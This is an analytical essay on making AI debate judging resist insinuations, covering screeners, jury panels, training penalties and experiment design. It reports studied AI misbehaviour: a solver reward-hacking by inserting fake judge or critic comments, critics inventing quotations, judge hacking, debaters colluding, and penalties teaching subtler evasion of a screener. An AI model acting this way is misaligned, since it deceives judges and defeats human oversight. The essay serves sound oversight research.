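Fingerprint experts do not need to know a suspect's criminal history to compare two prints, yet Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that they learn about it more than 40 percent of the time. In experiments, experts have reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when the background information changed. Dror considers it a fallacy that willpower can remove such a bias, and warns that trying can strengthen it through ironic processes.

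As a remedy, he recommends controlling what examiners see and when. They first analyse the print from the crime scene and write down its features, and only then look at the suspect's print. Otherwise they may see in a blurred crime-scene print whatever the suspect's clear print has led them to expect. Under this method, called linear sequential unmasking, examiners who change their analysis after seeing the suspect's print must document the change, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that applies to other kinds of evidence and starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

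Designs like these are already in use. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a working procedure for searching a fingerprint database. The examiner receives the crime-scene print without names or other irrelevant details, and sees the possible matches only after analyzing it.

A developer could order the material in an AI debate in the same way. The judge would first read the certified quotations, which are the most objective part, and record a probability for each answer. The judge would then read the arguments and have to give a reason for any large change. Suppose a judge of the lighthouse debate puts the probability of 1924 at 65 percent after reading the keeper's entry and the invoice, then lowers it to 45 percent after B's last turn. If the screener had missed the insinuation, the judge would have to write a reason like "A seems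 to be avoiding the second page", and might notice that no evidence supports it.

The comparison with fingerprints is limited because a suspect's record is irrelevant to whether two prints match, whereas the arguments in a debate are supposed to affect the verdict. Without A's point that lamps wear out, the judge may not see how an invoice from 1931 fits with a change in 1924. Judges who commit to an early opinion may also resist a good argument against it.

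The forensic methods fit the screener's work more closely, because the screener can rule on a remark without knowing which debater has won before or which answer the developer believes. A second screener could review the rulings, but should read the drafts without seeing what the first one decided. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites the only empirical study of how firearm examiners verify each other's conclusions, which found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. This suggests that agreement means little when the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, although more disagreement does not prove that the second examiner was right.

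### Leaving less room for a hint

Debate rules can also reduce how many insinuations reach the screener. Certified quotations already do this in part, and Khan and colleagues tested limiting debaters to them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, played both the debaters and the judge. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers conclude that letting debaters write in their own words helps the one defending the wrong answer. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

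A debate made up only of quotations would exclude B's remark, but also A's explanation of the invoice. A debater could still mislead by quoting selectively. The test used AI judges and questions about short stories, where one passage can often settle the answer. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, a judge would probably need more explanation.

Liu and colleagues limited their debaters to a fixed pool of evidence, the facts of the detective story, which both sides could read in full. This lets a screener recognize invented facts. It would not have stopped B, whose remark works because the judge cannot see the rest of the pool. A neutral index, written before the debate, would help. If page 2 were listed as "stores received", most judges would lose interest in it. The judge could also have the right to open any page that a debater mentions without quoting. A judge who followed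 B's hint would then find a list of coal and paint, so B would have no reason to give the hint. If there were thousands of pages, the judge could not read them all but could still open the one in dispute, much as the honest debater in the photograph game reveals a single pixel.

How the judge reads the transcript also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes two programming problems from experiments with AI judges. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram with n points, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. With no critic, the judge tried a few easy cases and accepted the program. A critic then pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail, with three points and a total of 3. The judge recalculated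 the minimum for three points, got 5, and rejected the program.

In the second problem, the critic correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table that seemed to check this, but the table relied on a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. The judge rejected the criticism with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, the judge had checked for itself in at least 91 percent of these verdicts after a full debate. In one of the other two pairings, the rate fell from 82 percent after consultancy to 31 percent after a debate, and in the other from 67 to 53 percent. Having a critic present seems to have made these weaker judges check less. The study covered only five pairings of AI models,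 so this is at most weak evidence of how people would behave.

In objecting to the tree program, the critic told the judge exactly what to calculate. A judge who asks what they could look up to test each argument will find nothing for B's remark, which is a reason to give it no weight. A developer could require judges to support each reason with a certified quotation. The detective debates suggest caution, though, because judges who relied on physical evidence in them still mostly sided with the manipulated debater.

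Developers can also shorten the debate, which leaves fewer places for an insinuation. Where debate helped the AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that keeping only the critic's first speech left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. But the last speech always goes unanswered, and the later speeches may still be useful for training, which the experiment did not test.

### What a screener gets wrong

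A screener can cut a remark that should stay or keep one that should go. If the second page really did date the lamp to 1931 and B had no space left to quote it, cutting B's remark would remove the judge's only sign that the page mattered. Strict rules could also protect a misleading debater. If A had quoted half a sentence and left out the word "not", B should be able to say so. The second rule above therefore allows a debater to criticize the opponent's quotations if the criticism includes the missing words. But a debater who has used up the quotation allowance could not include them, so the protocol might reserve some extra space for them.

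However, some insinuations look innocent. If the screener had cut only the sentence that begins "One wonders", the transcript would still contain "The keeper's report has two pages." A judge who assumed that this sentence was relevant would still form the same suspicion. Rules strict enough to exclude it would also exclude many harmless descriptions of documents.

In an invented example, debaters make 1,000 remarks, of which 100 are insinuations and 900 are fair. A lenient screener catches 60 insinuations and wrongly strikes 9 fair remarks. A strict screener catches 90 insinuations but wrongly strikes 90 fair remarks.

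| | Lenient screener | Strict screener |
|---|---|---|
| Insinuations caught | 60 | 90 |
| Insinuations missed | 40 | 10 |
| Fair remarks wrongly struck | 9 | 90 |
| Share of strikes that are correct | 87% | 50% |

Let m be the average number of percentage points by which a missed insinuation distorts a side's chance of winning, and let w be the same figure for a wrongful strike. If the distortions simply add up, the total is

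lenient: 40m + 9w
strict: 10m + 90w

The strict screener does less damage only if 30m is greater than 81w, so m must be more than 2.7 times w. If a missed insinuation is worth 10 points, as B's remark was in the earlier example, the average wrongly struck remark must be worth less than 3.7 points. Many fair remarks are worth less than that because they repeat something or add little, but an argument that would have decided the debate could be worth far more.

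How strict the screener should be also depends on how common insinuations are. If only 20 of the 1,000 remarks were insinuations, the strict screener would catch 18 of them instead of 12, but would strike 98 fair remarks instead of about 10. A missed insinuation would have to do almost 15 times as much damage as a wrongful strike to justify the strict screener. A developer should therefore estimate how often debaters insinuate before choosing how strict to be, and repeat the estimate as training changes the debaters.

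These figures also affect whether to mark strikes in the transcript or delete them silently. Half of the strict screener's strikes remove fair remarks, so a judge who thinks less of a debater after seeing a marked gap would be punishing the debater for a fair remark half of the time. Silent deletion avoids this, but it still removes the fair remarks.

Returning a remark for rewriting does less harm than cutting it, because a debater with a fair point can usually restate it with a quotation. If two thirds of the wrongly struck remarks came back in an acceptable form, the strict screener would lose 30 fair remarks and the lenient one 3. The strict screener would then do less damage whenever m was more than 0.9 times w. This optimistically assumes that no insinuation gets through on the second attempt.

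Strictness can also do considerable harm for little benefit. Elasky and colleagues first gave one of their AI judges a prompt that encouraged scepticism. The judge rejected many more correct answers, without a matching drop in the wrong answers it accepted. The harm appeared mainly in consultancy, where the judge had no critic's arguments to read. The judge was evaluating answers, not screening remarks, but a screener told to be suspicious could fail in the same way.

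The calculation above adds up distortions regardless of which side they favour. Suppose a screener who believes the lamp dates from 1931 wrongly strikes 15 percent of A's fair remarks and 5 percent of B's. If the two sides make the same number of fair remarks, the average is still 10 percent, but B now has an advantage in every debate on this question. The judge cannot see this if the deletions are silent. An AI screener built on the same model as one of the debaters might also be more lenient towards that debater's style.

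To look for such favouritism, a developer could run each debate twice with the answers swapped, as Khan and colleagues did to compare debaters, and have someone who does not know the screener's rulings classify the remarks in the drafts as fair or insinuating. The screener should strike the same share of fair remarks from each side and miss the same share of insinuations. The number of strikes may still differ, since one side may insinuate more often.

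## Whether several judges resist a struck remark better than one

A screener will miss some insinuations and may catch others only after a judge has read them. If a panel of several judges votes on the same debate, it can outvote the one or two members a remark happens to sway, but this works badly when the remark makes every judge slightly more likely to choose B.

### What a majority vote cancels

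Suppose five judges vote independently, and each has a probability p of picking the right answer. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five judges decide independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. One judge's misreading often does no harm, because the majority is wrong only if at least two others are wrong too. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows.

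Now suppose that B's remark, even after the screener strikes it, lowers every judge's accuracy to 55 percent. The judges still vote independently, but the majority is right only 59.3 percent of the time. A 5-point drop in each judge's accuracy thus lowers the panel's accuracy by 9 points. The vote cancels mistakes that the judges make separately, but the remark pushes all of them the same way.

How much a panel magnifies the push depends on how divided the judges are:

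| Accuracy of each judge, without and with the remark | Accuracy of a majority of five, without and with the remark | Panel's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 68.3% and 59.3% | 8.9 points |
| 75% and 70% | 89.6% and 83.7% | 6.0 points |
| 90% and 85% | 99.1% and 97.3% | 1.8 points |

A panel removes most of a struck remark's influence in an easy debate but nearly doubles that influence in a hard one. The lighthouse debate was hard, with B winning half of the individual verdicts without the remark and 56 percent after it was struck. With panels of five, B would win 61 percent after the strike, so the residual influence, R, would rise from 6 points to 11.

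Adding judges can make a panel less accurate. If the struck remark lowers each judge's accuracy to 47 percent, a panel of five is right 44 percent of the time and a panel of 101 is right 27 percent of the time.

These figures hold only if the remark is the only shared influence on the judges' errors. Judges who also tend to make the same mistakes for other reasons count as fewer independent votes. A standard formula gives the effective number of judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of about 0.21 reduces ten judges to an effective 3.5.

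*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar number, 3.51, for a panel of ten AI models that compared pairs of responses. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the panel, because majority voting diluted its vote with weaker, largely redundant ones. People may have less in common than AI models do, but judges of a debate all read the same transcript, so they may still share errors.

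### Panels of people who read the same debate

To test two kinds of voting, Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had each judged a debate alone and afterwards sorted them into groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote would have given the right answer in 43.1 percent of the 72 groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it (p = .028). With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, the figure rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent (p = .028). After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, which is too small a difference to show which method is better.

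These results compare panels before and after a debate, not panels with single judges. Individually, the same 216 people gained 13 points, since 43 switched to the right answer and 15 switched away from it, while the groups gained 19. The larger gain is expected, because a majority vote of three multiplies a shift by about 1.5 when judges are near 50 percent. The debates moved readers towards the truth on average, and voting magnified that shift. It would magnify a shift caused by an insinuation in the same way.

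Weighting judges' votes by confidence adds a further risk. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the more confident judges were more likely to have chosen the manipulated side, so weighting would have given more influence to the judges whom the devices had swayed.

Carro and colleagues also let 127 participants discuss the debate in text chats of two to four people after giving their own answers. A coordinator posted neutral prompts and closed each chat after three to ten minutes. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, so accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. Another 105 people each chatted with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance.

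Discussion did help some all-AI panels. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, each judge with an assigned persona, improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1. The copies tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that varied juries could make it harder for debaters to exploit a judge's systematic errors. But a varied jury protects against an insinuation only if some of its judges are immune to it, and differences in background or opinion don't guarantee that.

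None of these experiments included a planted or struck remark. Every member of a panel read the same unedited transcript, so the results don't show whether voting or discussion reduces the influence of a remark the judges should disregard.

### Juries that talk about forbidden evidence

Discussion may have one advantage over voting, which is that a judge can point out to the others that B could have quoted the second page of the keeper's report and did not. Suppose each of five judges has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing this. At least one will notice in 67 percent of panels, but three or more will notice in only 6 percent. If a judge who notices can always convince the others, panels that discuss the case will reject the insinuation far more often than panels that only vote. However, a judge with an appealing theory about what the page contains might be just as convincing.

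Experiments with mock juries have given mixed results on whether groups disregard struck evidence better than individuals. *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence* (London and Nunez, 2000) reports two experiments in which inadmissible evidence biased jurors less after they deliberated than before. In the first, jurors who had deliberated disregarded incriminating evidence that the trial judge had excluded to protect the defendant's right to due process, although the just verdict hypothesis predicts that jurors will resist such a ruling. The second experiment gave the same result with weaker evidence and also showed that jurors could not accurately tell how much the evidence had affected their verdicts.

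Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, found that deliberation strengthened the influence of news coverage on mock jurors. The jurors, who included 617 adults from jury rolls, saw the coverage before watching the trial. Some of it contained incriminating facts, and some was merely likely to stir up feeling. Instructions did not reduce the influence of either kind. A delay of several days between the coverage and the trial reduced the influence of the factual coverage but not of the emotional coverage.

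The pattern in the table above may explain the conflict. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed studies comparing individuals with groups and found that neither was consistently more biased. They then built a model in which a rule turns the members' initial opinions into a group decision. Whether the group was more biased than individuals depended on its size, the members' initial opinions and the strength of the bias, but most of all on the rule. Under a majority rule, a small bias grows when opinion is divided and shrinks when nearly everyone agrees.

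Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999), in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, tested this by giving people prejudicial news coverage and one of two versions of a case. Juries were more biased than individual jurors when the evidence left the verdict open, and less biased when it was one-sided. This would explain why the other two experiments disagree if London and Nunez used a more one-sided case than Kramer and colleagues did. Those experiments also differed in the kind of prejudicial material they used. News coverage reaches jurors before the trial and can affect how they interpret all of the evidence, while inadmissible testimony arrives among other evidence and comes with a ruling that jurors can remind one another to follow.

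Juries also tend to become more lenient as they talk, which can make them seem to have disregarded forbidden evidence when that evidence is incriminating. Ruva and Coy (2020), in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, studied 495 mock jurors on 96 juries who had read coverage against the defendant, coverage against the prosecution, or neither. According to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, jurors who had read neither and jurors who had read coverage against the defendant both became less likely to vote guilty after deliberating, and their final verdicts no longer differed significantly. The bias from coverage against the prosecution didn't fade in this way, and deliberation strengthened it on juries where everyone had read that coverage.

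Leniency can't explain why deliberation strengthened the effect of incriminating coverage in the study by Kramer and colleagues. But it is a reason to doubt that London and Nunez's encouraging result would carry over to AI debate, where neither answer has a presumption of innocence in its favour. AI debate is also meant for hard questions, which are likely to divide judges, and groups magnify a bias when their members are divided. Even in court, deliberation doesn't reliably remove the influence of inadmissible evidence. Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999, and listed inadmissible evidence among the factors with consistent effects on jury decisions.

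### Giving some judges a clean transcript

If the screener catches B's remark before anyone reads it, the obvious course is to delete it for everyone. If the ruling comes after five judges have read it, the developer could tell those judges to disregard it and also recruit new ones, whose transcript never contained it. The new judges may still make mistakes, but not because of this remark.

In the example where new judges are right 60 percent of the time and judges who read the remark are right 55 percent of the time, a single new judge is slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five who read it (60 percent against 59.3). A majority vote of three new judges is right 64.8 percent of the time, and adding two of the original five leaves that figure almost unchanged. A developer who has paid for new judges should therefore train the debaters on the new verdicts alone and keep the old ones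 for comparison.

A disagreement between the groups in one debate is very weak evidence that the struck remark had an effect. With the same figures, five new judges and five original ones would reach opposite majorities in 47 percent of debates, but two panels of five that had never seen a remark would do so by chance in 43 percent. The developer therefore has to combine many debates and check which way the verdicts differ. The remark still influences the original judges if they choose the side that made it more often than the new judges do, and they have overcorrected if they choose that side less often.

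The direction of the difference doesn't show which group is right, so the developer could also compare the groups' accuracy on test questions with known answers. If the judges with the clean transcript did worse, the screener may have been removing useful remarks. The comparison can't measure the effect of insinuations the screener missed, since both groups read those.

The two groups should not talk to each other before voting. In *Keep your Bias to Yourself* (Ruva and Guenther, 2017), 648 mock jurors deliberated on 126 juries, some of which mixed people who had read different coverage of the case. The findings suggest that bias can spread to jurors who never saw the coverage. Juries whose members had read coverage with opposite slants could reach less biased decisions, but deliberating together did little to correct how jurors interpreted or remembered the evidence. When only one debater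 has insinuated something, there is no opposite slant to balance it.

Ruva and Coy also found that bias could spread on mixed juries. The University of South Florida reports that jurors who had read coverage against the prosecution swayed the others to vote not guilty 81 percent of the time, while those who had read coverage against the defence swayed them to vote guilty 38 percent of the time. The general drift towards leniency probably explains some of that gap. In the lighthouse debate, a judge who had read B's remark could pass the insinuation on to the other judges by asking why A never quoted the second page.

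The main cost is money. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each judge, five new judges for each of 1,000 debates would cost $22,500 before bonuses. A developer could save by recruiting new judges only for debates where a ruling comes late, plus a random sample of other debates with strikes to check whether the original judges still follow struck remarks. A developer that already has ten judges could split them in half at no extra cost, but would have only five verdicts for training. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority verdict of nine judges would be right 73 percent of the time, and that of five judges only 68 percent.

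## What debaters learn if a struck remark still helps them win

Panels and fresh judges can limit a struck remark's effect on a single verdict. But when a developer trains debaters on the verdicts, the debaters can learn to make such remarks even if the screener strikes every one, as long as some judges still lean towards the side that made them.

### From a small advantage to a habit

Suppose a debater makes one choice in each debate, whether to insinuate, and does so with probability q. Insinuating changes its chance of winning by G. Policy gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the log-odds of insinuating in whichever direction raises the average reward. The average adjustment per step is

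change in log-odds = η × G × q(1 − q)

where η is the learning rate, a number the developer sets. If G is positive, q keeps rising towards 1, however small G is. A smaller G only slows the rise, because the number of steps needed to reach any given frequency is inversely proportional to G. In the lighthouse example, B's remark gained 10 points when it stood and 6 when the screener struck it. Striking every such remark would not stop B from learning to make them. B would just need about 1.7 times as much training.

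Real training is noisier than this, and noise can hide a small advantage. To detect a four-point difference between two win rates near 50 percent, an experimenter would typically need about 2,400 verdicts on debates with the remark and another 2,400 on debates without it. Debaters trained only on human verdicts might never get a signal that clear. But a reward predictor can score far more debates than people can judge, and if it has learned the judges' weakness, it will reward the remark consistently.

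A habit of insinuating would also transfer easily between debates. B's question about the second page would work in almost any debate about a document if the page number were changed. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2026 experiment with mathematics problems. A system trained to convince an AI judge kept more of its gains in reward on new problems than a system trained on correct answers did. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

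### How large a penalty has to be

A developer can make insinuating unprofitable by subtracting a penalty, p, from a debater's reward whenever the screener strikes one of its remarks. Let p be in units of win probability, so that a penalty of 0.1 costs as much as a 10-point drop in the chance of winning. Let d be the chance that the screener strikes the remark. With probability 1 − d the remark stands and gains E, the exposure effect. With probability d it gains only R, the residual influence, and costs p. The expected gain is therefore

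G = (1 − d)E + dR − dp

The incentive disappears when G is zero or less, which requires

p ≥ ((1 − d)E + dR) / d

Suppose that E is 0.086, the average shift that Liu and colleagues found for a set of rhetorical devices that did not include insinuation. Suppose also that R is 0.04 and that the screener strikes 70 percent of insinuations. Without a penalty, an insinuation gains 0.3 × 0.086 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 0.054. Dividing by 0.7 gives a minimum penalty of about 0.077. Kenton and colleagues use the share of eight sampled verdicts as the reward, so this penalty is smaller than the value of one verdict, 0.125.

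| Chance of a strike, d | Gain without a penalty | Smallest penalty that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.072 | 0.241 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| 70% | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| 90% | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Even with the perfect screener in the last row, a debater gains R from a remark that is struck without a penalty, so insinuating helps the debater whenever R is positive. If the screener deletes remarks before the judge reads them, R is zero and every penalty in the table falls by 0.04. The formula leaves out the space an insinuation takes up. Under a limit of 100 words per turn, a debater gives up some other argument to make room for it, which lowers the gain a little.

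The more serious simplification is that d stays fixed. A debater in training can try many wordings, and a penalty favours the ones the screener misses. Suppose a blatant insinuation has E = 0.10 and R = 0.04 and the screener strikes it 90 percent of the time, while a subtle one has E = 0.05 and R = 0.02 and the screener strikes it 20 percent of the time. Without a penalty, the blatant one gains the debater 0.046 and the subtle one 0.044. With a penalty of 0.077, the blatant one loses 0.023 and the subtle one still gains 0.029, so the penalty would teach the debater to be subtle. A developer who sets p from the screener's success rate at the start of training will probably set it too low.

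### What trained debaters have learned

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how quickly training can produce such habits, although its judge was an AI model. One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress in the debate training. For comparison, they trained one solver without a critic on the same judge's verdicts, and another directly on the correct answers.

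The solver without a critic soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, which is known as reward hacking. One of its tricks was to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions did this when training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's instructions included the words "Ignore persuasive language", so a general instruction to disregard persuasion did not prevent the trick. The instruction may still have slowed its spread, since there was no version without those words.

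With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. The solver without a critic had peaked at 72.6 percent and the one trained on correct answers at 77.3 percent, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between them. The judge's verdicts also kept tracking the correct answers for much longer with a critic than without one. Slower learning may explain part of this difference, because the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and devoted only half of each batch to the solver's answers.

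The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess, prevented the collapse. At 150 words, the critic still turned to bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

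In most runs, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. This suggests that telling debaters not to insinuate will have little effect if insinuating raises their reward.

Other training experiments have produced mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about a text and found that an AI judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Wells and colleagues used easier problems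 and also restricted how long the debaters could reason, which may explain why their judge was less reliable. The problem also arises outside debate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that training a model on its own verdicts fails because those verdicts do not reliably track correctness.

Judge hacking is the exploitation of a judge's biases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyse it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three show that a dishonest debater could win if the judge's errors are systematic, and argue that a protocol has to withstand the worst claim a debater can steer the judge towards. Suppose a judge rules correctly on 99 of 100 small claims. If the claim that settles the debate is picked at random, the judge is right 99 percent of the time, but a debater who can choose the claim can win by picking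 the one the judge gets wrong. If a struck insinuation still reliably swayed the judge, that would be a systematic error of this kind. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own debates, in which the sides were fixed, test only the average case.

No published experiment appears to show debaters learning to insinuate. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, solvers who could answer the critic came closest when they resorted to accusatory language, but their accusations were open rather than insinuated. The training results above also come from experiments with AI judges, and people may be less impressed by capital letters and more susceptible to hints than those judges were.

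A critic's bad habits may also do little harm. In an article about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They accept that the critic may lie, provided the solver learns to answer correctly. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones, and an insinuating critic lowers both figures by 10 points. The solver still gains 40 points by being right, so it learns the same lesson. If the critic instead lowers the figures to 5 and 3 percent, the solver gains only 2 points and learns very little.

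This defence does not apply to the lighthouse debate, where each debater argues for its own answer. Whenever B's remark wins it the verdict, B is rewarded for defending the wrong date. When one model plays both roles, as in this experiment, a habit it learns as critic might also carry over into its answers.

### Fair criticism under a penalty

A penalty also makes fair remarks riskier if the screener sometimes strikes them by mistake. Suppose a fair remark raises a debater's chance of winning by g, the screener wrongly strikes it with probability f, and it is worth nothing once struck. The debater gains by making it only if

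g > fp / (1 − f)

With a penalty of 0.077 and a 10 percent chance of a wrongful strike, a remark has to be worth more than 0.9 points for a debater to gain by making it, and most useful arguments probably are. If the chance is 50 percent, the remark has to be worth more than 7.7 points. Criticism of what an opponent has left out is the most likely to face a chance that high, because it looks so much like an insinuation. The penalty could therefore discourage criticism that exposes selective quotation.

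Kenton and colleagues similarly worry that their word limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. A word limit is easy to enforce fairly because software can count words, but deciding whether a sentence insinuates something takes judgment.

One remedy is to penalize a debater only if a sentence returned for rewriting breaks the rules again. But a debater could then try an insinuation, keep its full effect if the screener misses it, and drop the subject without penalty if the screener catches it. With the numbers above, each attempt would gain the debater an average of 0.3 × 0.086, or about 0.026. To remove that gain, the developer would have to set a penalty of at least 0.037 for the first strike, even though the judge never saw the remark.

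Another option is to leave the punishment to the judge. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges how to treat a debater caught lying, but they expected a norm of penalizing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. However, their judges sometimes erred because a dishonest debater persuaded them that the honest one had lied. Under such a norm, an insinuation about the opponent's honesty could lead the judge to penalize the honest debater.

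### Objecting to everything

If checking every sentence takes too many resources, a developer could have the screener rule only on remarks the opponent objects to. Each debater then has a reason to object to everything the other writes, since any objection might remove an argument and a failed one carries no penalty.

Charging for failed objections changes this. Let v be what A gains from a successful objection, c the cost of a failed one, and s the chance that the screener upholds it. Objecting pays only if

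s > c / (v + c)

If the strike reduces B's gain from 0.086 to 0.04, A's chance of winning rises by 0.046. If A also receives B's penalty of 0.077, v is 0.123. A penalty of 0.03 for a failed objection then discourages A from making objections with less than about a 20 percent chance of success, and a penalty of 0.123 discourages those with less than a 50 percent chance.

The larger deduction would also deter A from objecting when B's insinuation is subtle and the screener has only a 40 percent chance of recognizing it. It might not protect B's best arguments either. If a fair argument is worth 20 points to B and nothing once struck, A gains 0.277, including the penalty, by having it struck, and should object whenever the chance of success exceeds 31 percent.

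Giving B's penalty to A makes objecting more tempting, but it also discourages collusion. If nobody receives the penalty, each strike reduces the debaters' combined reward, so both could do better by letting each other insinuate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns of such an arrangement, "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", in debates that are not zero-sum. If whatever each debater loses through penalties and failed objections goes to the other, their combined reward stays constant and they cannot both gain from a pact.

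The same paper notes that a losing player may deliberately complicate a game to make the outcome less predictable. A losing debater could easily do this with objections if the judge could see them. Even an unsuccessful objection might make B look as if it has something to hide or, as with mock jurors, draw more attention to the disputed remark. The screener should therefore rule before the judge reads the turn and keep the objection out of the transcript.

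A developer could also limit each debater to two objections and return any that the screener upholds. This needs no estimate of v or c, but a debater would probably save its objections for the opponent's strongest arguments.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AI systems in a game related to debate, in which an estimator evaluates the arguments of competing provers. They found misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. A developer who introduces penalties, or deducts reward for objections, would therefore need to read the debates that training produces, including the remarks that the screener let through.

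## How to measure the influence of a struck remark in an AI debate

To set a penalty for insinuations, a developer needs an estimate of R, the residual influence. A laboratory could estimate it with ordinary online participants, but would need several thousand.

### Five versions of each debate

The questions need known answers, so that the experimenter can score the verdicts. Questions about a document that the judges cannot open would work, as would detective stories. Two AI systems debate each question, and the experimenter adds one insinuation to the last turn of one side. Each judge reads one debate in one of five versions:

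| Version | What the judge sees where the insinuation would be | What a comparison with the first version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Never present | A neutral sentence of the same length | – |
| Left standing | The insinuation | The exposure effect, E |
| Struck, plain instruction | The insinuation crossed out, with a request to disregard it | R after a plain instruction |
| Struck, reasoned instruction | The same, with an explanation of why the insinuation supports neither answer | R after an explanation |
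| Marked gap | A note that the screener removed a sentence | The effect of the gap itself |

The neutral sentence keeps the turns equally long, in case judges favour the debater who writes more. Silent deletion doesn't need a separate group, because the transcript would be much the same as the first version. Beforehand, all judges should read the same notice saying that a screener may strike remarks.

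In the two struck versions, the judge has to read the insinuation before learning of the ruling. If the ruling came first, the experiment would test the effect of a warning. The reading page that Liu and colleagues built for their detective debates could enforce this order. Judges had to open one turn at a time, wait for a short countdown and mark the turn as read before continuing. The ruling could appear once the judge marks the last turn as read, and the verdict buttons could then unlock.

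Judges given the reasoned instruction should form a separate group because people may use forbidden information on purpose. About 70 percent of participants in Dietvorst and Simonsohn's *Intentionally Biased* (2019) thought that information they were supposed to ignore would make their answers more accurate. In another of their studies, participants guessed how somebody else would answer a quiz question. They first said whether they would use the correct answer if they knew it, and then a random half learned it. Knowing the answer affected the guesses only of those who had said they would use it.

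Dietvorst and Simonsohn also ran a mock trial with 571 participants and an illegally recorded confession. Guilty votes fell when the trial judge explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without a warrant. According to Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know*, more detailed explanations worked better. This suggests giving judges of AI debates a reason such as "If judges count sentences like this one, the AI systems will learn to write more of them." That reason holds even when the struck remark is informative, so an instruction that includes it would make a useful sixth version. But judges who want to ignore a remark may still fail to, as the bonus in the Wells experiment suggested.

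### Insinuations from both sides

In half of the debates, the side with the correct answer should make the insinuation, and in the other half, the side with the wrong answer should. Let a be the chance of a correct verdict without the remark, and suppose that the struck remark adds R to its own side's chance of winning:

| Who insinuates | Chance that the insinuating side wins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
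| The correct side | a + R | a + R |
| The wrong side | 1 − a + R | a − R |
| Average | ½ + R | a |

If the judges' accuracy a is 60 percent and the struck remark's influence R is 4 points, the insinuating side wins 64 percent of the debates in which it is right and 44 percent of those in which it is wrong. The average of these two win rates is 54 percent, compared with 50 percent if the remark had no influence, while average accuracy stays at 60 percent.

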